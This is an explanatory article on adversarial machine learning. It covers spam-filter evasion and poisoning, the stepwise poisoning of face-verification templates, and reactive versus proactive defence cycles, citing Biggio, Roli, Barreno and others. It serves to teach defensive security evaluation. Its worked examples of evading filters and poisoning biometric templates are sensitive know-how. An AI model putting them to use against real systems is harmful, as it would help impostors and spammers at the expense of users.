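# The reactive and proactive arms race between adversaries and machine-learning systems

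## Learning systems that face an adaptive opponent

Machine-learning systems that guard against abuse, such as spam filters, malware detectors and fraud monitors, face people who want them to fail. The *adversary* is the person, group or program that tries to make the system fail for its own benefit. The *learner* is the algorithm that fits a model to data, together with the model it produces, and the *designer* is whoever builds, tests and updates the learner. Spammers reword their mail to get it past a filter, the designer studies the new mail and changes the filter, and the spammers reword again. Researchers call this contest an arms race. They call it reactive when the designer responds to attacks that have already happened, and proactive when the designer simulates attacks on the system before releasing it.

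### How a spam filter learns

A spam filter is a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. It works on features, which are measurable properties of the message. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes several ways to turn an email into features. The designer can record whether each word is present, how frequent it is compared with ordinary language, or how often each short run of characters occurs.

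The learner derives its rule from training data, which are messages already labelled correctly. Test data are the messages the filter must classify after training, either a labelled batch that the designer held back to evaluate it or, in a wider use of the term, the mail that arrives once the filter is running.

Naive Bayes was at first quite successful against spam, according to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). Suppose it is trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and "cheap" appears in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The word's weight is the natural logarithm of that 20 to 1 ratio, about 3.0. If "meeting" appears in 10 spam messages and 150 legitimate ones, its weight is about −2.7. A simplified filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold, say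 1.

Such a filter produces a false positive when it blocks a legitimate message, such as a sister's note about cheap flights, and a false negative when it lets spam through. "Positive" means that the filter flagged the message as spam. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and most people would rather delete some spam by hand than lose a legitimate message.

Suppose a spammer's message scores 3.0 because it contains "cheap". If the spammer writes "che4p", an example from *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), the filter has no count for the string and the score drops to 0. If the spammer keeps "cheap" and adds "meeting", the score drops to 0.3. Either message gets through. Real spammers learned both tricks early. Dalvi and colleagues report that they broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation and inserted innocent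 ones.

### The stationarity assumption

The filter's weights fit old mail. We expect them to fit new mail because we assume stationarity, which means that the data a learner meets in use follow the same distribution as its training data. If P<sub>T</sub> is the distribution of the training data and P<sub>E</sub> is the distribution of future mail, stationarity means that P<sub>T</sub> = P<sub>E</sub>. Only then is the error rate on the messages at hand a fair estimate of the error rate on future messages.

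The usual way to estimate a classifier's performance, k-fold cross-validation, rests on the same assumption. The designer splits the labelled data into k equal parts, trains on all but one, measures the error rate on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has served once as the test. The estimate is the average of the k error rates. This method can expose a filter that has memorised its training messages, but not one that will fail when the mail changes, because all k parts come from the same collection. For this reason, Biggio, Fumera and Roli argue in their April 2014 journal article, *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, that the classical methods cannot measure security.

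An opponent who reacts to the filter changes the mail in a particular way, which Barreno and colleagues write out as a sequence. The designer chooses a learning algorithm H. Training data X come from P<sub>T</sub>, and training produces the filter f = H(X). The adversary has a procedure A that takes whatever is available of X and f and yields the distribution of the data to come:

P<sub>E</sub> = A(X, f)

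So the formula for the data that will test the filter includes the filter itself. Mail collected before f existed can't represent P<sub>E</sub>, no matter how much of it there is. Suppose cross-validation shows that the filter catches 95% of the spam containing "cheap". That figure may be correct for that mail, but the filter may still miss nearly all of the same sales pitches a week later, when the spammers have switched to "che4p".

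An attack usually changes only part of the data distribution. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the adversary can alter malicious messages but not innocent ones. Biggio and colleagues keep the stationarity assumption for every component that an attack does not affect. This restriction matters to designers who want to anticipate attacks, because without it any future distribution would be possible.

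### Drift and adversarial change

Mail also changes even when spammers do nothing. Concept drift is a change in the data distribution over time, and *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) lists seasons, changed demand and ageing sensors as typical causes. Drift can affect the inputs, as when holiday offers fill the inbox every December. It can also affect the relation between inputs and labels, as when a newsletter that a reader used to welcome becomes a nuisance.

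Adversarial change depends on the filter and is aimed at it, unlike seasonal change, such as the shift in mail each December. A designer who notices a seasonal change can retrain on recent mail, and the new filter will not affect the seasonal pattern. Dalvi and colleagues thought that learners built to follow drift would not solve the adversarial problem, because such learners let the data change over time but do not allow the change "to be a function of the classifier itself".

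*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) treats adversarial change as a special kind of concept drift that affects only the malicious class, depends on the deployed classifier, and is intended to make that classifier perform worse. Because the drift depends on the classifier, the designer of a spam filter has some influence over how spam will change next. The adversary can also study the drift detector and try to evade it. Conventional detectors working with partly labelled data failed to detect adversarial drift that Sethi and Kantardzic had introduced into data streams. Since they generated the attacks themselves, the result shows that such evasion is possible, but not how common it is.

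Ordinary drift and adversarial change also call for different tests. Biggio and colleagues observe that with ordinary drift, the designer wants to know how quickly the classifier recovers after a change. In a security test, the designer tries to identify the attacks worth countering before the classifier goes into use.

It is harder to classify a seller of garden tools who emails only customers who asked for her offers. A spam filter blocks her messages because they contain the word "cheap", so she writes "low-priced" instead. Her new wording depends on the deployed filter as directly as a spammer's does, and she chose it to get past the filter.

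A change can therefore depend on the model without being adversarial. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of what it predicts. Traffic forecasts, for example, alter traffic without any hostility. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) counts adversarial attacks as one case of performative prediction. In this literature, D(θ) is the distribution that arises after a model with parameters θ is deployed, and it has the same form as the formula for P<sub>E</sub> above.

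The seller differs from the spammer in how her success affects the filter's errors. When her message gets through, the filter makes one fewer false positive, which the designer also wants, whereas a spam message that gets through adds a false negative. Barreno and colleagues remark that attacker and defender would not be adversaries if their goals were aligned, and by that standard the seller is not an adversary.

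This answer is only as certain as the message's true label, which is somebody's judgement. If half of her customers have forgotten that they signed up and now regard the offers as junk, the same edit is a repair for some recipients and an evasion for the others, and the designer can't tell which from the text of the message. Stationarity fails in both cases, so honest senders who adapt to a filter also make its old test results less reliable.

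### Kinds of attack

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks along three axes, and later researchers adopted the scheme with small changes.

The first axis is influence. A causative attack alters the training process through the training data, while an exploratory attack targets the finished model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) uses the terms that are now common, poisoning and evasion. A poisoning attack tampers with training data so that the learner produces a worse model, and an evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The old and new terms do not match exactly, since "exploratory" also covers attacks that probe a model or flood its users without disguising anything.

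The second axis is the kind of security violation. An integrity violation lets malicious input through as false negatives. An availability violation obstructs legitimate use, usually through false positives. The 2006 scheme had only these two, and later versions add privacy violations, in which the adversary extracts confidential information from the learner, such as an enrolled user's biometric data. The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks, which concern one message or one victim, to indiscriminate attacks, in which any error of the right kind serves the adversary.

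For spam filters, Barreno and colleagues illustrate the combinations of influence with integrity and availability as follows.

| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: wanted mail is hard to reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory** | Obfuscate words that the filter blocks, or swap them for rarer synonyms | Send spam under the victim's address, so that bounces and angry replies bury the inbox |
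| **Causative** | Send harmless messages built from the words of a planned spam, so that retraining clears those words | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that retraining turns those words against legitimate mail |

The poisoning attack on integrity is the least obvious of the four. The planned spam might read "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Some weeks earlier, the adversary sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which a person would read as harmless advice. A filter that records only which words are present extracts identical features from both messages, so retraining on the advice as legitimate mail makes it more likely to accept the spam. The adversary has to ensure that the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and the attack is harder with words that strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

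Poisoning can take little data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes, a widely known statistical filter, useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages. Barreno and colleagues also cite a general limit that Kearns and Li proved in 1993. An adversary with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of at most ε whenever β ≥ ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 5%, that fraction is about 4.8%. A better algorithm will not help past this bound, but a particular filter may fail well below it, as SpamBayes did.

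### What the adversary knows

Biggio and colleagues list five things an adversary may know about a classifier: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained model with its parameters, and the feedback the classifier gives on inputs sent to it.

An adversary with full knowledge, also called perfect knowledge, knows everything about the system. In the example above, the spammer can read the weights of "cheap" and "meeting" and compute the smallest edit that brings a message under the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues made this assumption. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that it was unrealistic and proposed instead to study how an adversary learns enough about a classifier to attack it. The assumption is surely unrealistic for spammers, but it is useful as a worst case, because an adversary with the same powers and less information can do no more damage.

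Limited knowledge means anything short of full knowledge of the system. Typically, the adversary knows the features and the type of algorithm but has neither the training data nor the weights. Biggio and Roli describe how such an adversary can collect data from a similar source and use it to train a surrogate classifier. The adversary then develops an attack on the surrogate and tries it on the real target. Spammers can do this because spam and ordinary mail are easy to collect.

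Some authors use the term "zero-knowledge attacks" for attacks in which the adversary can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Biggio and Roli think the name is misleading because someone attacking a malware detector, for example, must know at least what kind of features it uses. Adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that monitors what programs do when they run.

Keeping the algorithm secret still helps the defender. Barreno and colleagues reasoned in 2006 that an adversary who doesn't know what type of boundary separates the classes might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, whereas one who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes. A face-recognition experiment by Roli and colleagues illustrates the effect of an attacker's knowledge. Their system updated each user's stored template from recent photographs it had accepted,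 and the attacker submitted a series of fake faces that gradually turned the victim's template into the attacker's own. An attacker who had only a similar picture of the victim, of the kind found on social networks, also succeeded, but needed more fakes than one with perfect knowledge. The published curves cover only one attacker and one victim, so they are weak evidence of how large this difference usually is.

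The level of attacker a designer should assume depends partly on how much average performance the designer is willing to give up for security. Barreno and colleagues follow the habit of computer security and prefer to overestimate the attacker, but they concede that an algorithm hardened against the worst case will generally do less well on average, so a hardened mail filter will sort more ordinary mail wrongly.

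### From spam research to the arms race

Biggio and Roli date the first work in the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues, at Berkeley, asked whether machine learning can be secure in general, using intrusion detection as their running example. A group at the University of Cagliari in Sardinia then compared reactive and proactive arms races, in papers by Roli and colleagues (2013) and Biggio and colleagues (2014). In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) returned to the Berkeley question and made the violation of stationarity central to it. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, where many later papers start its history because the discovery that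 imperceptible changes to an image could fool deep networks had begun to draw wide attention by then. They have an interest in the matter, since that account leaves out their own earlier work, but the dates of the papers support them.

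## The reactive cycle and its four stages

In a reactive arms race, the adversary and the system's designer each wait for the other to act, then respond. In 2013, Roli and colleagues drew this exchange as a four-stage cycle. The adversary (1) analyses the system and (2) devises an attack. The designer then (3) analyses the attack and (4) develops a countermeasure, such as retraining the learner or adding features. The adversary then returns to stage 1 to analyse the changed system.

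The four boxes appear only in their figure. The text beside it describes two moves, one for each player, and Biggio and Roli also describe the reactive cycle in two steps. Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the same group in Cagliari, keeps the four boxes but relabels stage 2 as "devise and execute attack" and stage 3 as "analyze attack's effect". Russu's labels are a little more accurate, since a designer can react only to an attack that someone has carried out, and often notices the damage before identifying the method. Two moves are enough to show whose turn it is, but four stages make it easier to locate delays and breakdowns, because noticing an attack and repairing the filter are separate jobs that fail for different reasons.

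The stages are easiest to follow on a word-weighing filter like the earlier one, with new invented weights. "Cheap" now weighs 2.0, "pills" 1.5, "meeting" −1.8, and any unknown word 0. The filter adds the weights of a message's words to a bias of −1.0, which is the same for every message, and blocks the message if the total is 0 or more. "Cheap pills" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so the filter blocks it.

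### Stage 1: the adversary analyses the system

The spammer needs to know what makes the filter block a message. She can't see the weights, but she can open an account with the mail provider, send herself variants and see where they land. Suppose she tries four. "Cheap pills" (2.5), "che4p pills" (0.5) and "cheap pills meeting" (0.7) all go to the spam folder, while "che4p pills meeting" (−1.3) reaches the inbox. She has learned from four yes-or-no results that she needs both edits, without knowing any of the weights.

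More detailed feedback makes the analysis easier. If a face-recognition system reveals its matching score, an attacker can alter a fake face a little at a time and keep every change that raises the score, a method called hill climbing. Designers have tried to hinder this by reporting the score in coarse steps. Russu notes that other researchers had already shown that this defence is ineffective, and that attackers could reverse-engineer classifiers from their decisions alone. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) focuses on these decision-based attacks, in which the adversary sees only the final decision. It concludes that defences that respond during an attack are necessary, but that an attacker who adapts will eventually get past them unless the defences adapt too.

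Probing takes time and can expose the adversary. This matters little to a spammer with spare accounts, but more to someone trying to unlock a stolen phone. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) notes that Apple's Face ID allowed five failed attempts before it required a PIN. An adversary who practises on a surrogate classifier avoids this exposure, but the attack may not work on the real target.

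The analysis can also be wrong. A filter that has learned from each user's own mail may treat the spammer's test account differently from her victims' accounts. The designer may also update the filter between the test and the campaign, or add random variation to its decisions. Russu lists such randomisation among the proposed defences against reverse engineering.

### Stage 2: the adversary devises an attack

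The adversary next has to produce an altered input that gets through and still does its job. Russu treats this as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original malicious input, g the classifier's score and d a measure of how far two inputs differ. The adversary looks for the version x′ that

minimises g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d<sub>max</sub>,

where d<sub>max</sub> is the largest change she can afford.

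The right measure of difference depends on the type of data. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, so Russu uses the ℓ<sub>1</sub> distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature. For a filter that records only whether each word is present, this distance is the number of features changed. For images, the Euclidean (ℓ<sub>2</sub>) distance fits better because a faint change to every pixel is harder to see than a strong change to a few.

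In the invented example, respelling a word changes one feature, because the filter has no feature for the new string. Adding "meeting" also changes one feature. With a single change, the lowest score the spammer can reach is 0.5, which is still too high to get past the filter. If "meeting" is the only innocent word she knows, her best message with two changes is "che4p pills meeting", which scores −1.3. Respelling both "cheap" and "pills" would also work, with a score of −1.0.

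A spammer who gets a message past the filter still does not know whether it will sell. "Che4p pills meeting" looks less trustworthy than "cheap pills", so presumably fewer readers will buy. An attack can therefore evade the filter and still fail commercially. The designer would count it as a false negative anyway, so a filter's error rate is a poor measure of how much the adversary earns. Malware writers face a stricter limit than spammers, because their altered code must still run and do its damage.

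Many people can reuse an attack that one skilled person devised in stage 2. Biggio and Roli describe automatic tools, such as phishing kits, that let unskilled people launch sophisticated attacks. Phishing kits break into vulnerable websites and hide fraudulent pages there.

### Stage 3: the designer analyses the attack

The designer first has to notice that spam got through. The evidence has to come from outside the filter, because the filter's own records list "che4p pills meeting" as a legitimate, delivered message. It can come from users who press the "report spam" button, staff who read samples of delivered mail, or accounts that exist only to attract spam.

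Someone must then work out what the spammer did. In this example, the spammer made two edits that need different fixes. The respelling hid a word that indicates spam, while "meeting" made the message look more like ordinary mail. A designer who notices only the odd spelling will leave the filter vulnerable to the second trick.

Sorting and labelling the new mail takes labour and time, while the campaign continues. The labels may also be incomplete, because people delete spam without reporting it.

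The failure is worse if the designer mistakes the new mail for ordinary drift and retrains the filter on last week's mail, using the filter's own classifications as labels to save the cost of human labeling. "Che4p pills meeting" then enters the training data as legitimate mail. The retrained filter gives "che4p" a negative weight, which makes the attack more effective.

### Stage 4: the designer develops a countermeasure

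Some attacks are not worth responding to. Biggio and colleagues write in their 2014 journal article that the designer updates the classifier "if required", and a campaign that reaches only a handful of people may cost less than the repair.

The quickest repair is a signature, a fixed pattern that matches a known attack. Biggio and colleagues explain in their chapter on support vector machines that signatures are fast and filter out most attacks already catalogued, but that a minor variation is enough to evade them. A signature for the exact text "che4p pills meeting" would fail as soon as the spammer changed one character.

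Retraining goes further: the designer adds the reported messages to the training data, correctly labelled as spam, and fits the weights again. Suppose "che4p" now gets a weight of 2.2, "meeting" moves from −1.8 to −0.6 because it has started to appear in spam, and the other weights stay the same. The scores change as follows.

| Message | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| cheap pills | 2.5, blocked | 2.5, blocked |
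| che4p pills meeting | −1.3, delivered | 2.1, blocked |
| ch3ap pills meeting | −1.3, delivered | −0.1, delivered |
| cheap meeting (honest) | −0.8, delivered | 0.4, blocked |

Retraining stops the message that the designer studied. The spammer then writes "ch3ap", which has no weight in the filter, and her message gets through again with a score of −0.1. The update reduced her margin from 1.3 points to 0.1. If the weight of "meeting" had risen to −0.5, this message would have scored exactly 0 and failed. But she could still respell both "cheap" and "pills" in a new way and drop "meeting". That message would score −1.0 however often the designer retrained on earlier spellings, because the filter would have no weight for any word in it.

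A new feature can cover many respellings at once. Suppose the designer keeps the original weights and adds a feature with a weight of 3.0 for any message containing a word that mixes letters and digits. "Che4p pills meeting" now scores 1.7, and so does the "ch3ap" version, which the designer has never seen. The legitimate "cheap meeting" still scores −0.8. Designers of spam filters used the same approach against image spam when they added features that describe how a picture looks.

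Designing new features takes more thought than retraining, and the features cause new errors. A nurse's message about a "B12 meeting" now scores 0.2, so the filter blocks it. The spammer can also switch to "che.ap", which contains no digit and returns the spam's score to −1.3.

When choosing a countermeasure, the designer has to consider its effect on legitimate mail as well as spam. Biggio and colleagues say the designer aims to catch most malicious samples while keeping the false-alarm rate very low. If the designer tests a countermeasure only on the latest attack, it can perform very well in that test and still not meet this aim.

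### What reacting costs

The spammer's message works from when she sends it until the designer finishes stage 4, so even a designer who never makes a mistake can do badly. Let L be the time the designer takes to notice and answer an attack, and A the time the adversary then takes to find the next one. If every new attack works fully until the designer answers it, and every answer stops it fully, the adversary succeeds for a fraction L/(L + A) of the time.

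Suppose the designer needs 48 hours to respond to one spelling and the spammer needs 2 hours to find another. The spammer's mail then gets through 96% of the time. If the designer responds eight times as fast, in 6 hours, the mail still gets through 75% of the time. Making the search for a new attack eight times as long would have the same effect, because only the ratio of the two times matters. In practice, attacks fade gradually and several spammers work at once, but this simplified calculation explains why a designer may eventually block every attack and still deliver a great deal of spam.

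An attack that nobody notices stops the cycle at stage 3. L then has no limit, and the adversary has no reason to change anything. She therefore has a motive to keep her attack small enough to go unnoticed. A spammer who sends a few thousand messages a day may draw too few complaints for anyone to investigate, and may earn more over a year than one whose much larger campaign lasts a weekend.

The last line of the table shows that an update can harm people who had no part in the contest. An employee looking for a cheap meeting room wrote the same words before and after the update, but the filter now blocks her message because the weight of "meeting" changed after a spammer used the word. Office workers will go on writing "meeting" even if the spammer switches to another innocent word next week.

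The designer can guard against this by testing each update on a collection of legitimate mail before releasing it. However, testing lengthens stage 4, which gives the current attack more time.

Biggio and Roli object to a purely reactive approach mainly because even a fast and careful designer cannot prevent a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. Other researchers argue that reacting can be enough.

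### Attacking the update itself

Designers can shorten their half of the cycle by letting the system update itself, but adversaries can then attack the update process. The most closely studied case is face verification, in which a person claims an identity and the system compares the face at the camera with a stored template.

A face-recognition template made at enrolment gradually becomes less accurate as the face ages and the lighting changes. In template self-update, the system adds new images to the template when its confidence that they show the right person exceeds a threshold. This responds to natural drift rather than to an attack, but new data change the model, as in stage 4. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) explains that designers set the threshold very conservatively to keep impostors out.

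Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, showed in 2012 that an impostor could get in anyway. Their system used principal component analysis, a standard method of compression, to turn each photograph into a short list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. A user's template x<sub>c</sub> was the average of n enrolled images. The system scored a new image x by its closeness to the template:

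s(x, x<sub>c</sub>) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − x<sub>c</sub>‖)

It let the person in if the score reached an acceptance threshold. If the score also reached a higher update threshold θ, it moved the template towards the new image:

x<sub>c</sub>′ = x<sub>c</sub> + (x − x<sub>c</sub>)/n

The attacker wants to move the victim's template to her own face so that she can later log in without a disguise. She has to do this in steps, because an image updates the template only if it lies within a distance r = 1/θ − 1 of the template. She prints a fake face at exactly that distance, in the direction of her own face, and holds it up to the camera. This moves the template by r/n, and she repeats the procedure from the new position. If the two faces start a distance D apart, she needs about nD/r fakes, or about 20 when n = 10 and D = 2r.

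The number of fakes an attacker needs depends heavily on the update rule. In the version above, called a finite window, n stays fixed. Under an infinite window, the system counts every image it has ever accepted, so n grows and each new image moves the template less. The attacker then needs at least n(e<sup>D/r</sup> − 1) fakes, or about 64 in the same example. The infinite window is safer because it adapts more slowly, but this also makes it worse at following an ageing face. Biggio and colleagues point out this trade-off between adaptability and security.

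The test of the attack used 40 people, with 60 webcam photographs of each. Each person's acceptance threshold was set so that about 1% of impostor images would pass, and the update threshold so that none would. Each person attacked each of the others, which gave 1,560 pairs. The attackers had full knowledge, including the victim's template and both thresholds.

The main measure was the false acceptance rate, the share of the attacker's undisguised images that the system accepted as the victim's. Under the finite window, it rose from about 1% to between 10% and 20% after five fakes, and to nearly 50% for most victims after ten. Most attackers replaced the template completely within 10 to 20 fakes. The system recognised the real victim almost as often after five fakes as before, but considerably less often after ten. If the attacker stops at five, the victim therefore has no symptom to report,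 so stage 3 never begins.

These figures come from a setting that favoured the attacker. The victims did not log in during the attack, whereas in real use their own images could have pulled the template back. The system was also weak, and recognised several users less than half the time even without an attack. Still, the results weaken the case for a strict threshold. Without an attack, the threshold was so strict that most users' own photographs produced no update, so the mechanism did little to help them. An attacker who knew the threshold could still exploit the mechanism.

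Few real attackers would know so much. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to other matching methods, to users with several templates and to more realistic assumptions about what the attacker knows. Roli and colleagues found that an attacker who had only a similar photograph of the victim needed more fakes but still succeeded, and Russu's thesis reports the same pattern. On this evidence, keeping the template secret does little more than delay the attack.

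Lovisotto and colleagues doubted that these experiments were realistic. The attacker's "similar" photograph was the test image closest to the victim's average, which a stranger would be unlikely to find. More seriously, the attack works only if a printed face can fool the camera, and an attacker with such a print could log in at any time with a picture of the victim, without poisoning anything. Replacing the template also locks out the victim, who will then enrol again and undo the attack.

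Lovisotto and colleagues designed an attack to meet these objections. The attacker has one ordinary photograph of the victim and wears a series of coloured glasses, each pair computed so that the recognition network scores her face as slightly more similar to the victim's. The system adds her images to the template and keeps the victim's, so both people can log in afterwards. They tested the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs with three modern deep networks, and counted it as successful when the system accepted at least half of the images of the attacker without glasses.

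Attackers who knew the network succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts at adding an image. Those who had to compute the glasses on a surrogate network succeeded in only about 15%. Knowing the network mattered far more than the earlier work on missing templates would suggest, so designers benefit from keeping it secret. The glasses were only edited into photographs, and both success rates might well be lower if attackers wore real glasses in front of a camera.

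An attacker with more direct control needs less time. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues undermined a face-authentication system by placing a single crafted image in its training data.

Designers have responded by checking template updates. Biggio, Fumera, Russu and colleagues reported a countermeasure to template poisoning in *Adversarial biometric recognition*, and Russu describes such a check in his thesis. The system compares the current template with the one from k updates earlier and restores the older one if the distance between them exceeds a limit. Genuine updates should move the template in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas poisoned ones all move it in the same direction, by a total of kr/n. In Russu's example, the check caught the attack after four fakes. He concedes that an attacker could avoid it by taking smaller steps, but she would need many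 more of them.

Lovisotto and colleagues used the direction of template updates to detect over 99% of attacks after two poisoned images. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, their detector misses 7% to 14% of malicious updates and rejects the same share of honest ones (its equal error rate). A man growing a beard also moves his template steadily in one direction, so the detector may reject the updates he needs.

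## The proactive cycle and its four stages

Roli and colleagues in the Cagliari group report that they found the template-poisoning weakness by simulating attacks on an adaptive face-recognition system rather than by observing criminals. The simulations were part of what they call a proactive arms race, in which the designer works out what an adversary might do, tries it on the system, and repairs the weaknesses that matter before the system goes into use. Their diagram shows this cycle beside the reactive one.

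| Stage | Reactive cycle | Who acts | Proactive cycle | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse the system | Adversary | Model the adversary | Designer |
| 2 | Devise an attack | Adversary | Simulate the attack | Designer, in the adversary's place |
| 3 | Analyse the attack | Designer | Evaluate the attack's impact | Designer |
| 4 | Develop a countermeasure | Designer | Develop a countermeasure, if the impact matters | Designer |

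In the proactive cycle, the designer acts as both attacker and defender, so no one receives spam during the process. After stage 4, the designer runs the cycle again on the repaired system, since a repair can introduce a new weakness. The drawback is that the designer has to guess what adversaries would do, whereas the attacks in the reactive cycle are ones that real adversaries thought worth making.

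Biggio and colleagues connect the proactive cycle with security by design, the principle that engineers should make a system secure from the ground up. The opposite approach, security by obscurity, relies on keeping the system's details secret from the adversary. The spammer in the earlier example needed only four test messages to discover that "meeting" helps her mail get through, so a filter that depends on her not knowing this has little protection. Roli and colleagues accept that a designer may keep some secrets, given a good reason for each, and they say that designers often assume the adversary knows at least the features and the learning algorithm.

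### Stage 1: the designer models the adversary

An adversary model describes what the adversary wants, knows and can change. Biggio and colleagues assume that she acts rationally, so the designer can derive the adversary's best attack from this description.

The designer writes the adversary's goal as a quantity to maximise or minimise. A spammer might want to maximise the share of all spam that gets through. Someone trying to steal a particular user's fingerprint data from a login system might want to use as few queries as possible.

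The designer decides which of the five items listed earlier the adversary has access to: training data, features, algorithm, trained model and feedback. In their spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues assumed the adversary knew the features, the type of classifier, every weight and the decision threshold. An adversary who knows these gains nothing more from the training data or the filter's feedback.

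To specify capability, the designer must say whether the adversary can influence the training data, the test data or both, and whether she can change the proportion of malicious inputs. The designer must also say how many samples of each class the adversary controls, which features she can change, and by how much. The application limits these changes, since altered malware must still run, and an adversary often cannot change one feature without changing others that depend on it. In the spam experiment, the adversary could alter any spam message but no legitimate mail, and she could insert or disguise at most n<sub>max</sub> words per message.

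Given these assumptions, her strategy is to leave the proportion of spam unchanged, alter every spam message, and in each one make the n<sub>max</sub> changes that lower the filter's score most.

### Stage 2: the designer simulates the attack

The filter in this experiment adds up word weights like the earlier one. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 if word i is present in the original message and 0 if it is absent, let w<sub>i</sub> be the word's weight, and let x′ be the altered message. The adversary solves the following problem:

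minimise Σ w<sub>i</sub>x′<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ |x′<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>| ≤ n<sub>max</sub>

The second sum counts the words that differ between the two messages. The bias does not appear because it is the same for every message.

Disguising a word with a positive weight, or inserting one with a negative weight, lowers the score by the size of that weight, whatever else the message contains. The adversary therefore goes through the vocabulary from the largest absolute weight to the smallest and makes each change that lowers the score until she reaches the limit on changes.

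In the earlier invented filter ("cheap" 2.0, "meeting" −1.8, "pills" 1.5, bias −1.0), two changes lower the score of "cheap pills" to −1.3, which is low enough for delivery. A simulated adversary who is allowed three changes also disguises "pills" and lowers the score to −2.8. Biggio and Roli defend testing with the full allowance in this way. If the designer looks only for the smallest change that works, the designer learns the average change an attack needs, but not the worst that an adversary with a given allowance could do.

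Biggio and colleagues changed the lists of ones and zeros directly instead of rewriting the emails. This is quick and lets a designer test thousands of messages at every value of n<sub>max</sub>, but nobody checked whether a person could still read a message with those changes and want to buy something.

Next, the designer needs a test set that mixes attacked and untouched samples, because an adversary rarely controls everything that reaches the system. If the adversary manipulates a fraction a of the samples in class y, the distribution of that class under attack is

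p(x | y) = a · p<sub>attack</sub>(x | y) + (1 − a) · p<sub>D</sub>(x | y)

where p<sub>D</sub> is the distribution of the data the designer collected. The second term keeps the stationarity assumption for everything the adversary has left alone. There is usually no formula for p<sub>attack</sub>, so the designer generates a pile of simulated attack samples and draws from it at random.

To add each sample to the test set, the designer randomly picks a class, then whether the sample is an attack, then a sample of that kind. Suppose 60% of mail is spam and the adversary alters a quarter of it. A test set of 10,000 messages then contains about 4,000 legitimate messages, 4,500 unaltered spam messages and 1,500 altered ones. A filter that catches 95% of the unaltered spam but only 20% of the altered spam catches about 76% of all spam.

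The designer can use the same procedure to build poisoned training sets. When each attack sample depends on the ones before it, as in some poisoning attacks, the designer has to add the samples one at a time. In the template attack, for example, each fake face depended on where the template had moved. The scheme also allows for several kinds of attack at once, and for drift over time in data the attacker hasn't touched.

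### Stage 3: the designer evaluates the impact

A test at a single attack strength can mislead, so the designer repeats it with increasingly strong simulated attacks. A security evaluation curve plots the system's performance against attack strength. For evasion, strength may be the number of changed words, and for poisoning, the share of the training data that the adversary supplies. The curve starts at zero strength, which is the ordinary test result.

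Without an attack, the invented filter blocks all three of the spam messages "cheap pills", "cheap" and "pills". If the adversary may change one word in each message, the filter blocks only "cheap pills", and if she may change two, it blocks none. The curve therefore falls from 100% to 33% to 0%.

The curves for two classifiers can cross. Biggio and Roli sketch a hypothetical pair in which the classifier that is more accurate without an attack performs worse under a strong one. They also report measurements from iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system had to recognise 28 kinds of object. With co-workers, they attacked this system and tested a simple defence that rejected images far from all the training examples. The defence helped against small changes to an image, though it caused a few extra mistakes when there was no attack. A designer who tested only small changes would have missed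 that it failed against larger ones. It failed there because the network's internal description of an altered bottle of laundry detergent had become indistinguishable from that of a cup, although a person would still have seen detergent.

### Three experiments

Biggio and colleagues tried the method on spam filtering, biometric login and network intrusion detection. In each case they compared the conclusions a designer would draw from an ordinary test with those the designer would draw from a simulated attack.

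The spam experiment used the first 20,000 emails, in order of arrival, from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. Filters were trained on the first half of these and tested on the second. The designer has to choose among eight filters, each combining one of two learning algorithms with a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words. One algorithm is a support vector machine, which places the boundary between the classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples. The other is logistic regression, which fits weights that predict the probability of each class. Both produce a filter that adds up the weights of the words in an email.

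The performance measure combined the share of spam caught at every false-positive rate from 0 to 10%, because users will not tolerate a filter that blocks more than 10% of legitimate mail. All eight filters did about equally well without an attack, so the designer had no reason to prefer one based on ordinary testing. As n<sub>max</sub> rose, the filters' performance fell at very different rates, but it reached zero for all of them between 30 and 50 changed words, at which point every spam message got through. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength, so the designer should choose it.

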